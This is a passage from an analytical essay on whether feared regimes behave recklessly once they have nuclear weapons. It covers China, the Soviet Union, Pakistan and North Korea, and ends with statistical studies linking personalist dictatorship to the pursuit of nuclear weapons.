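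Analysts who expected China to be cautious did not always recommend a milder policy. RAND expected caution from China and the Institute for Defense Analyses feared escalation, but both recommended American nuclear forces in the region aimed specifically at China.

### How close did the United States come to attacking?

Kennedy was more alarmed than most of his analysts. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act if China did not give up its program.

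Kennedy hoped for Soviet help against the Chinese nuclear program. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He had political reasons to play down the danger, since plotting with Washington against another communist state would have embarrassed him, but his forecast was still one of the better ones anyone made.

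American officials also planned for an attack without Soviet help. That summer the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in December 1963 required a great many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, before the Chinese shot them down. The CIA continued to study sabotage by Taiwanese teams until at least early 1964.

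Nobody on the civilian side had yet worked out whether an attack was worth the cost. Robert Johnson did this in his April 1964 study, and raised several objections:

- American intelligence might not have found every important site.
- Even a successful attack would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
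- Much of the world would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack.

Johnson thought an attack might be justified if China committed a major aggression first.

His doubts about the intelligence were better founded than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they thought they had found the reactor at Baotou that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson believed was incomplete. That plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964, and even a fully successful raid on Baotou alone would have left it running.

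On September 15, 1964, a month before the test, Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They agreed it was better to let the test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and President Lyndon Johnson approved. They still wanted to ask the Soviets about joint action, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either of their countries. Johnson was also campaigning for election and presenting himself as the candidate of peace.

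Burr and Richelson show that there was serious planning for an attack, though Bundy later dismissed the episode as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Neither president ordered an attack, and no one knows whether Kennedy would have done so had he lived. The quality of the forecasts probably affected the outcome. After reading Robert Johnson's work in November 1963, Robert Komer, an official on the National Security Council staff, told Bundy that there was less reason to attack China if it was going to stay "basically cautious". If the alarming forecasts had prevailed, the United States might have started a war to prevent aggression that did not occur.

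The alarm had one useful result, which was to push American officials toward a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in December 1963 that China accounted for 95% of American interest in such an agreement. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Pentagon official. The committee considered attacks on China's nuclear sites but declined to recommend them, and called for an international treaty instead. Gavin credits it with helping to prepare the way for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

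### A live warhead over populated land

When China first tested a nuclear bomb, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has kept that promise in the sense that it has never used one in war, though it was not careful in every way. China gave up little by the promise at first, because a country with a handful of bombs had nothing to gain by firing them at a superpower.

On October 27, 1966, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of its own territory. Mao had begun the Cultural Revolution that year, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. Its young militants, the Red Guards, were seizing trains and attacking officials. An American journalist wrote in 2014 that Red Guards had launched the missile, perhaps without authorization. The episode sounds like an example of ideology producing nuclear recklessness.

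*Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) shows that the story was wrong. The journalist had relied on a case study whose only source for the claim was an excerpt from the autobiography of Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the program. Nie describes a deliberate decision by China's leaders. On March 11, 1966, before the Cultural Revolution started, Premier Zhou Enlai chaired the meeting that approved the test, and Mao and Zhou authorized the launch. Officials were afraid that Red Guards would delay the test by commandeering the train that was to carry the warheads.

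The leaders knew the risk. As the March meeting closed, Zhou acknowledged that an accident would amount to a crime against China's own population. The Chinese histories that Kulacki draws on attribute the decision to China's vulnerability. Enemy fighters could easily intercept China's bombers, so it needed a missile to have a usable weapon, and its leaders feared an attack before they had one. China could not test over the Pacific as the United States could. These histories are officially approved, and independent scholars cannot check them against the archives.

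If Kulacki is right, the people who blamed the Red Guards made something like the fundamental attribution error. But China's situation did not force anyone to launch. Zhou and Mao chose to endanger people who had no say, which is easier in a country without a free press or elections. The test is therefore weak evidence about revolutionary zeal, though it was still a failure of accident prevention.

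Ideology did great harm inside the nuclear program. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted about 80% of the managers at its research and manufacturing facilities and about 90% of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. The director of the main base died in the purge. Soldiers supporting the test site never learned about the radiation risks. The effect on nearby civilians is less certain. The Japanese professor Takada Jun estimated that fallout killed at least 190,000 people, but newer research by the physicist Hui Zhang indicates that the largest bombs exploded high in the air, which would have produced far less fallout than Takada assumed. None of the six forecasts, as Burr describes them, covered how China would treat the people who built and tested its weapons. A forecaster who took Mao's politics seriously might have predicted this well.

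### War scares, exports and a small arsenal

The 1969 border fighting with the Soviet Union fits poorly with predictions that a nuclear China would be cautious. Most historians think Chinese troops began it in March by ambushing Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. China had owned nuclear weapons for less than five years, and the Soviet arsenal was far larger. By August, Moscow was threatening China's nuclear sites. Mao took the danger seriously and directed the army to prepare for "an early war, a large-scale war, and a nuclear war".

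The State Department's intelligence bureau had expected China to probe for soft spots, but the Soviet troops it attacked were a strong opponent. RAND's prediction that China would accept only tolerable risks still holds if Mao judged a limited clash to be tolerable, although a prediction consistent with attacking a superpower rules out little. The fighting stayed well short of a major war, and the two governments opened talks that autumn. Waltz's followers can cite that restraint as support for his view, though his critics can reply that nuclear weapons did not prevent the clash.

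The forecasts of a fast-growing arsenal were badly wrong. *China as a Nuclear Power* (1964), a paper by the Office of International Security Affairs, urged officials to play down the program in public but take it seriously. Its forecast of missiles that could destroy New York and Washington by 1975 was far too early. According to Zhao, even in the 1980s China did not spend enough to ensure that its only intercontinental missile could reach the United States reliably. In 1965 the US Navy predicted that China would be able to launch missiles from submarines in a few years, but China did not test-launch one until the early 1980s. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* describes a small, unsophisticated and arguably very vulnerable force that China modernized only slowly for more than three decades.

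Chinese leaders may have shown this restraint because they understood how few bombs they needed, but Zhao thinks poverty explains it better. Mao compared competing with the superpowers to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Yet poverty cannot explain all of it. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping turned the country toward economic growth, and he and other senior officials ended work on two kinds of tactical warhead. They also chose not to deploy a neutron bomb that China had developed by 1988, because the low threshold for using such weapons did not fit a policy of deterrence.

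All six forecasts seem to have missed another danger, that China would pass nuclear technology to a friendly country. China later helped Pakistan's bomb program. In *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Burr writes that, as far as he can tell, nobody in 1964 anticipated China's apparent later role as a supplier of nuclear weapons and missile technology. American officials did worry that a Chinese bomb would lead China's rivals to build their own, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

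In October 1961 the CIA's daily bulletin reported a statement by China's foreign minister that the spread of nuclear weapons was nothing to worry about, because war would become less likely if more countries had them. This was the optimists' position, twenty years before Waltz's paper. The statement gave American officials a clue that China might help other countries get nuclear weapons, as it later helped Pakistan, a possibility missing from the studies of Chinese weakness. The belief may not have caused that help, since China also had a strategic reason to strengthen Pakistan against India.

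### The recent build-up

Zhao cites US government assessments that China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025 and will pass 1,000 by 2030. The United States has around 3,700 operational warheads. China has also moved toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. In 2019 the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry told a conference that such a posture would be incompatible with China's no-first-use pledge. Zhao believes the official did not know the armed forces were already pursuing it.

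The pledge remains official policy, but Zhao reports that authoritative military documents discuss threatening nuclear use to deter certain conventional attacks, which would at least strain the pledge. China also promised in 1964 to work for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, but that promise has had little visible effect on its policy. China stayed out of the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and has not joined it.

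Regime type cannot explain the change, since the Communist Party has ruled throughout. Money explains part of it, because China can now afford what its generals have long wanted. Zhao also attributes much of the change to individual leaders. Mao expected revolution and war, Deng wanted growth, and Xi Jinping believes that a stronger arsenal will steady relations with the United States. If Zhao is right, a leader's beliefs affect nuclear policy, but a forecaster would have to know who would lead China and what that person believed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) warns that it is hard to be confident in any account of Chinese nuclear thinking, because officials reveal so little.

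### How much can one case show?

China's record refutes the claim that a revolutionary government with a frightening leader will use the bomb as soon as it can, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely such a government is to use it. Suppose one forecaster in 1964 had put the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack by the end of the century at 20%, and another had put it at 2%. They would have given no attack an 80% and a 98% chance, so its absence should shift the odds toward the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The forecasts about missiles are more informative because they gave dates and quantities and turned out to be wrong.

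China's caution may also have depended on the policies that worried officials recommended. The United States kept powerful nuclear forces in the Pacific, and in December 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the US military posture there generally adequate through 1970. Someone who had warned of Chinese aggression could argue that the warning helped prevent it. Nobody can observe how China would have acted without those forces, or if it had never built the bomb.

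The successful forecasts were also conditional. Robert Johnson expected restraint because of the "great asymmetry" between American and Chinese power, and he made his claim about the balance of power only for "the indefinite future", not permanently. A China with 1,000 warheads and missiles that can reach any American city no longer fits his description. His reasoning still applies, but it now leads less easily to a prediction of restraint.

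## How did other feared nuclear states behave?

The Soviet Union, Pakistan and North Korea have all frightened American officials, as China did in 1964, and none of them has used a nuclear weapon in war. But the Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty against biological weapons, equipment from Pakistan's nuclear program reached three other countries, and North Korea helped Syria build a reactor.

### The missiles in Cuba

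The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that as early as 1947 people thought a nuclear third world war was almost inevitable. The superpowers probably came closest to such a war in October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Nikita Khrushchev seems to have had several reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews the scholarship and ranks two highest: narrowing the American lead in long-range missiles, and protecting Fidel Castro's government from invasion. The fear of an invasion was reasonable, because the United States had backed a failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the CIA had a program to topple or kill Castro. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, and he assumed Kennedy would have to live with missiles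 in Cuba just as he had to live with those. He was fond of Castro as a fellow revolutionary, so ideology played some part, but any Soviet leader would have worried about the weak missile force.

The Cuban Missile Crisis was more dangerous than American officials knew at the time. The Soviet Union shipped 164 nuclear warheads to Cuba, 60 of them for missiles that could reach the United States. The other 104 were for shorter-range weapons, and American officials did not learn about them until a conference in Havana in 1992. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended attacking Cuba, and an invading army might have landed among nuclear weapons that its commanders did not know were there. Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts Kennedy's refusal to attack among the reasons the crisis ended peacefully.

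Khrushchev did not fully control his own forces either. He had forbidden them to shoot at American U-2 spy planes, but on October 27 a Soviet general in Cuba authorized his men to shoot one down, and the pilot died. Kennedy had said he would answer such an attack with an air strike, but he decided against it. That evening he promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove the missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

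Castro, by contrast, had told Khrushchev in a letter of October 26, collected in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962), that an American invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger "forever". Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to strike first and rejected it because it would start a world war in which Cuba would burn first. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote. Both men were communists, so their shared doctrine cannot explain why one urged a nuclear strike and the other refused. Their situations may explain it better, since Castro expected an attack within three days. A ruler who thinks he is about to lose everything is the hardest case for Waltz's theory.

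Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. Nobody can check that estimate, but Khrushchev showed restraint only after taking an enormous risk, and his restraint required a matching concession from Kennedy.

### A secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

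The Soviet Union committed one of the worst known violations of an arms treaty. Britain proposed a worldwide ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and President Nixon ended the American program to build them that November. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, just as it was agreeing to the ban.

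The Soviet biological weapons program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. By 1990 it had tested 13 disease agents for use as weapons, and its factories could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program's main organization, lists the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB among the participants.

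The breach could last so long because it was secret. The treaty did not provide for inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed them from the British draft. No Soviet newspaper, court or opposition party could expose the program. Western governments learned its scale only when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989.

Soviet officials who wanted slightly more openness about the country's biological weapons program could not get it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that the outbreak was under investigation. The defense minister objected five days later, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day. The documents also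 show officials misleading Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. But Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the program existed and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders.

A lack of independent checks does less to explain why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons in the first place. They may have thought the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American program was continuing in secret. A history that Leitenberg co-wrote, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the false stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Leitenberg later judged, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, because the deception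 might have led the Soviets to make more anthrax without being the reason they violated the treaty.

The American deception was a secret operation that no one outside it supervised. But the National Security Council and the CIA discovered it in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. The Soviet violation continued for at least seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

This is good evidence for forecasts from regime type, because someone who expected a closed one-party state to cheat on a treaty that had no inspections would have been right. Elections did not quickly solve the problem, though. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first elected president, promised in 1992 to abolish the program and dismiss the officers who ran it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

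### Did the bomb embolden Pakistan?

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. Indian planners worried that Pakistan's generals were too rash to trust with them. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil that threatened India's main supply route in the far north. Pakistan claimed the soldiers were irregular fighters. Indian troops drove most of them back in a hard uphill campaign, and the conflict ended in July, after the United States pressed Pakistan to withdraw.

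Kapur argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that nuclear weapons made the operation possible. India had about twice as many combat aircraft as Pakistan and would probably have won a long conventional war. If both countries had been confident that such a war would stay conventional, Pakistan would have had good reason not to provoke one. The risk of escalation protected Pakistan, because India could not answer a small attack with a large one without risking nuclear war. It also gave other governments a reason to intervene in the dispute over Kashmir, which Pakistan wanted. This reverses the stability–instability paradox, because here the danger of nuclear war encourages a smaller conflict.

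Kapur relies partly on interviews from 2004. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, recalled that the country's leaders had thought since the late 1980s that the bomb would stop India from retaliating for Pakistan's support of an insurgency in Kashmir. A senior diplomat, Jalil Jilani, said that Pakistan had felt less threatened and more confident since its nuclear tests.

Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College disagrees in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*. Four army generals planned Kargil, and the researchers with the best access to them found that they hardly thought about nuclear weapons. One of the four, Pervez Musharraf, had been proposing a similar operation for years. His superiors had always refused, but he became head of the army in October 1998, under a prime minister who paid little attention to regional affairs. Pegahi thinks India's restraint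 also had ordinary causes. About 1,500 Pakistanis crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, compared with 30,000 in 1965, when India responded by widening the war. In 1999 India wanted only to remove the intruders, and attacking elsewhere would not have helped much.

Pegahi has better evidence about the planners. Bhutto was out of office in 1999, and neither she nor Jilani was one of the four generals who planned the attack. But the tests and Musharraf's promotion came within five months of each other, so this case alone cannot show which mattered more. That makes Pegahi's claim that Pakistan would probably have attacked anyway hard to support. Kapur has a stronger case about India, whose former army chief told him that worry about a nuclear response had contributed to India's caution. Kapur's explanation rests on Pakistan's military weakness, while Pegahi's depends heavily on who ran the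 army and how little civilians restrained them, as Sagan would expect. Neither explanation depends on Islamic ideology or irrational leaders.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, did more lasting damage than the fighting at Kargil. In 1975 he left a job in the Netherlands with copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a list of nearly 100 companies that could supply parts. The next year Pakistan's prime minister gave him autonomous control of enrichment. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) reports that by the mid-1980s Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and he later sold abroad through many of the same channels.

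| Customer | What Khan's network reportedly supplied |
|---|---|
| Iran | More than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies through 1995 |
| North Korea | Centrifuges, drawings and technical data, perhaps in exchange for missile technology |
| Libya | 20 complete centrifuges, parts for another 200, and blueprints for a nuclear weapon |

Libya alone reportedly paid more than $100 million. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for 1,000 more centrifuges to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Musharraf, by then president, pardoned him.

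Khan said there had never been "any kind of authorization" from the government, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004). Many people doubted this. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Khan "was not working alone", according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Military personnel accompanied Khan to North Korea, and a 1999 government advertisement on nuclear equipment exports listed gas centrifuges for sale. Musharraf denied that any official had been involved.

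Pakistan failed to secure its nuclear technology against transfer. Its leaders either knew about the sales and allowed them, or did not know and had let one man run a nuclear program with what an aide to Musharraf called "a complete blank check", according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. The customers had little in common ideologically. Iran was an Islamic republic, North Korea a communist dynasty and Libya the personal dictatorship of Muammar Qaddafi.

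Democracies contributed to the failure too. Khan learned the technology at a Dutch company and bought parts from European firms. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

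### North Korea and the Syrian reactor

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. Pagliarini (2021) quotes an expert who in 2017 saw "multiple realistic pathways" to a nuclear war with North Korea. Many Americans expected the bomb to make the country's government more aggressive.

North Korea's conduct offers little clear evidence that nuclear weapons made it more violent. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. International investigators blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility. Later that year its artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. But North Korean agents had tried to kill South Korea's president with a bomb in Burma in 1983 and blown up an airliner with 115 people aboard in 1987, long before the country had nuclear weapons. The violence after its first nuclear test in 2006 seems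 to continue that earlier pattern. One worrying exception is a 2022 law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of North Korea's nuclear forces.

North Korea was much less careful about spreading nuclear technology. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one that made North Korea's own plutonium. Syria denied this, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

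After North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would treat any transfer of nuclear weapons or material as a grave threat, but work on the Syrian site continued. Deterrence is weaker against helping another country build a reactor than against a nuclear attack, because a government can hide its help for years and has little reason to believe that anyone would start a nuclear war over a half-built reactor.

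North Korea's other failures are easier to connect with how it is governed. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, then secretly pursued uranium enrichment, although the United States was also late delivering what it had promised. In 2014, a United Nations commission found that North Korea's government was committing crimes against humanity and estimated that it held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps. The government has nevertheless been careful enough so far not to start a nuclear war.

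### The one country that used them

The United States, a democracy, is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. In August 1945 it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

The atomic bombings of Japan rule out any simple claim that democracies do not use nuclear weapons, but they do not show that democracies are more dangerous than dictatorships. The United States was the only country with the bomb, it was nearing the end of a world war, and Japan could not retaliate in kind. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done in the same position. The case fits Waltz's view that fear of retaliation restrains governments, since the only nuclear attacks came when the attacker had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

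Democratic checks were also weak in 1945. The US government kept the bomb secret from voters and nearly all of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. This secrecy removed much of what makes a democracy's decision about using a weapon different from another government's.

### Has alarm outrun the record?

Gavin thinks that Americans have consistently exaggerated the dangers of the spread of nuclear weapons. Experts predicted a third world war, then that irresponsible states would rush to get the bomb, then a nuclear terrorist attack, but none of these happened. He also points out that the United States considered preventive action against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, China in the 1960s and North Korea in the 1990s, so the alarm about "rogue" states after 2001 was not new.

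Gavin's explanation for American alarm about new nuclear states has little to do with anyone's ideology. A nuclear weapon lets even a weak country deter the United States, which limits what American leaders can do abroad. They therefore tried to stop friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb, and put pressure on France, South Korea and Taiwan. If Gavin is right, American alarm about a country's bomb is weaker evidence about that country's character than it seems. He thinks that having fewer nuclear weapons would probably be good, but that using force to reduce their number probably would not be.

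Mueller (2010), in *Article Review 1*, goes further and thinks Gavin overstates even the dangers of the Cold War, because Soviet leaders never planned the kind of direct aggression that nuclear weapons are meant to deter. That is hard to reconcile with what historians now know about Cuba, where the Soviet general who had the U-2 shot down might have helped to start a world war without planning to.

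Many historians reply to the optimists that the world was lucky. Sherwin quotes former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who credited the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to "plain dumb luck". According to an essay from the Cato Institute, either people have been extraordinarily lucky or they overstated the risks. But even if the risk was serious, avoiding nuclear war would not have required extraordinary luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%.

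Survivorship bias makes the record harder to interpret. An all-out nuclear war might leave few historians to study it, so people who can look back on the nuclear age are likely to see a peaceful one, however dangerous it was. But plenty of people would have survived to record a smaller attack, such as North Korea destroying one city, so the absence of such attacks is real evidence. The record also omits the states that never got the bomb. Gavin notes that Saddam Hussein's captured recordings show he wanted one to coerce other countries as well as to deter them. If outside pressure stopped the most dangerous candidates, the behavior of those that succeeded would make the whole group look safer than it was.

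Policies driven by alarm may also have produced some of the restraint, as they may have with China. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin 2019) describes recent research on how far the United States went to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, sometimes in collusion with the Soviet Union. Gavin concedes that these efforts could have prevented a disaster. But alarm also created danger when American efforts to overthrow Castro gave Khrushchev one of his main reasons for putting missiles in Cuba.

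### What 187 years without an attack can show

Counting from their first tests, the four feared states have had nuclear weapons for a combined 187 years.

| State | First test | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 |
| China | 1964 | 62 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 |
| Total | | 187 |

None of them made a nuclear attack in that time. If each state had the same chance p of making one in any year, independent of other years, the chance of 187 years without an attack would be (1 − p)^187. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%, since a larger p would make a record with no attacks very unlikely. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of years, which gives 3/187, or about 1.6% a year.

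At an annual risk of 1.6%, one state would have a 55% chance of making a nuclear attack within 50 years (1 − 0.984⁵⁰), and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 96%. These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. The record fits a risk of nearly zero just as well, so both Gavin and his critics can cite it.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the years are not independent. Kim Jong Un has ruled North Korea for most of its time as a nuclear state, so another year without an attack under him adds little new evidence. Suppose the risk depends entirely on the ruler, and some rulers would use the bomb while others never would. The sample is then the roughly twenty people who have controlled these arsenals, rather than 187 years. Twenty rulers without an attack are compatible with as many as 14% of rulers being willing to launch one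 (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Possible American retaliation has also helped restrain all four states, so if that threat became less believable, the risk could rise in all of them at once.

The count also leaves out threats, so the table treats years with nuclear threats as quiet, although restraint in use includes not coercing others. Khrushchev used the fear of nuclear war to press the West over Berlin between 1958 and 1962, and Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

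## Does regime type predict nuclear behaviour across many countries?

A handful of feared states cannot show whether regime type matters in general. Political scientists have looked for a pattern by comparing nearly every country since 1945. Most studied which states try to build nuclear weapons rather than how states handle the weapons once they have them.

### Democracies and autocracies looked alike

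Democracy could plausibly make a country either less or more likely to build nuclear weapons. Parliaments and a free press make it harder for a few officials and scientists to run a weapons program in secret. But nuclear weapons have often been popular with the public in France, India and Pakistan, so an elected leader may gain support by building them.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided proliferation into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They measured regime type with the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). Neither a country's level of democracy nor a move toward democracy had a clear effect on exploration or pursuit. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reached a similar result using their own list of nuclear programs, and called claims about the influence of domestic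 politics "much exaggerated". By 2011, when Scott Sagan reviewed the research, one of the few things most scholars in the field agreed on was that democracies and autocracies were similar in their nuclear behaviour.

This is plausible, since ten countries have built nuclear weapons and five of them (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) were democracies when they did.

### Separating personalist dictators from the rest

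*Making It Personal* (2014), by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, argued that earlier studies were wrong to put all dictatorships in one group. Way was revising his own earlier result. He and Weeks expected personalist dictatorships, those dominated by a single leader, to seek nuclear weapons more often than other regimes.

They identified these regimes with eight yes-or-no questions, mostly from data collected by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. The questions include whether the leader personally controls the security forces, whether high office depends on the leader's favor, whether the politburo or its equivalent is a rubber stamp, and whether the leader has murdered, jailed or exiled dissenting officers. A regime counts as personalist if more than half the answers are yes, and few regimes score near that threshold. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist dictators, but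 Nikita Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who later led the same communist parties, were not, so the classification captures something that a leader's professed ideology does not.

Way and Weeks had two reasons to expect personalist rulers to be more likely to seek nuclear weapons. First, these rulers have a stronger motive, because they fear being overthrown both by foreign governments and by their own generals. A strong conventional army would help protect them from foreign governments but would make a coup more likely to succeed. Saddam Hussein was so afraid of a coup that he restricted communication between his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are less able to stage a coup. Second, personalist rulers face weaker checks. Kim Jong Il could spend heavily on nuclear weapons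 while North Koreans starved, because nobody in his government could stop him.

The motive may have grown stronger since then. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who gave up their nuclear programs, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi, later lost power and their lives. Way and Weeks also suggest that personalist rulers tend to be narcissists who want the bomb for its grandeur. This is the weakest part of their explanation, because their main examples are men already notorious for seeking nuclear weapons.

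### How large is the difference?

In a 2012 draft of their article, Way and Weeks report how often regimes pursued nuclear weapons. Using Singh and Way's updated dates, personalist regimes did so in 7% of their years in power, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

A study that groups all autocracies together can easily miss a gap of this size. Suppose a third of autocracies are personalist and pursue the bomb in 7% of years, while every other regime does so in 2%. Autocracies would then average about 3.7%, and a study with few nuclear programs might not be able to distinguish that from the 2% for democracies.

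Personalist regimes might differ from others in ways that also affect their interest in the bomb, so Way and Weeks used a logistic regression covering 1946 to 2009. If p is the probability that a country is pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, their basic model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × personalist + c × land borders + time terms

where "personalist" is 1 or 0, and the time terms allow for the number of years the country has gone without a program. A country leaves the data once it has the bomb.

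Way and Weeks control for land borders because a country with many neighbors tends to face more threats. Controlling for how often a country gets into military disputes could hide part of the effect they wanted to measure, because personalist rulers start more disputes. For the same reason, economists studying how education affects pay do not control for occupation, since education raises pay partly by leading to better jobs.

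Way and Weeks then added an index of national capabilities and a measure of wealth. They also separately modelled when countries first started a program. The table shows their results as ratios, so a 3 means that a personalist regime has three times the odds, or three times the yearly risk, that other regimes have.

| Factors taken into account | Odds of pursuing, Singh and Way's dates | Odds of pursuing, Jo and Gartzke's dates | Risk of starting, Singh and Way's dates | Risk of starting, Jo and Gartzke's dates |
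|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 11.2 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Borders and capabilities | 10.7 | 26.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Borders, capabilities and wealth | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| The same, without the smallest economies | 5.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The estimated odds of pursuit fall sharply in the third row, mainly because economic data were missing for the years after 2000, when North Korea was still working toward its first test. Leaving out those years without controlling for wealth lowers the estimates by nearly as much. The estimate is imprecise, since it halves without that one decade and the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 5.0 runs from about 1.2 to 20.

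The figures for starting a program are a better guide to what rulers want. Singh and Way date Libya's unsuccessful pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003. Odds based on their dates count each year of a program separately, so Libya's long failure counts for more in those odds than a quick success would have. Personalist regimes still appear two to three times as likely to start a program, but there were only 15 to 17 starts, and just four of the eight estimates are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

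The finding held under three different measures of international rivalry, and when North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya were each left out in turn. It also held in a comparison of the same country under different rulers, which controls for any fixed national trait that might make a country want nuclear weapons.

Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies, but they may still have differed, since their estimated odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were 1.5 to 1.9 times as high. Knowing only that a country was a dictatorship was much less informative than also knowing what kind. Even knowing that a regime was personalist is a poor guide to a single case, since such regimes were not pursuing nuclear weapons in at least 93% of their years in power.

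### Regimes or leaders?

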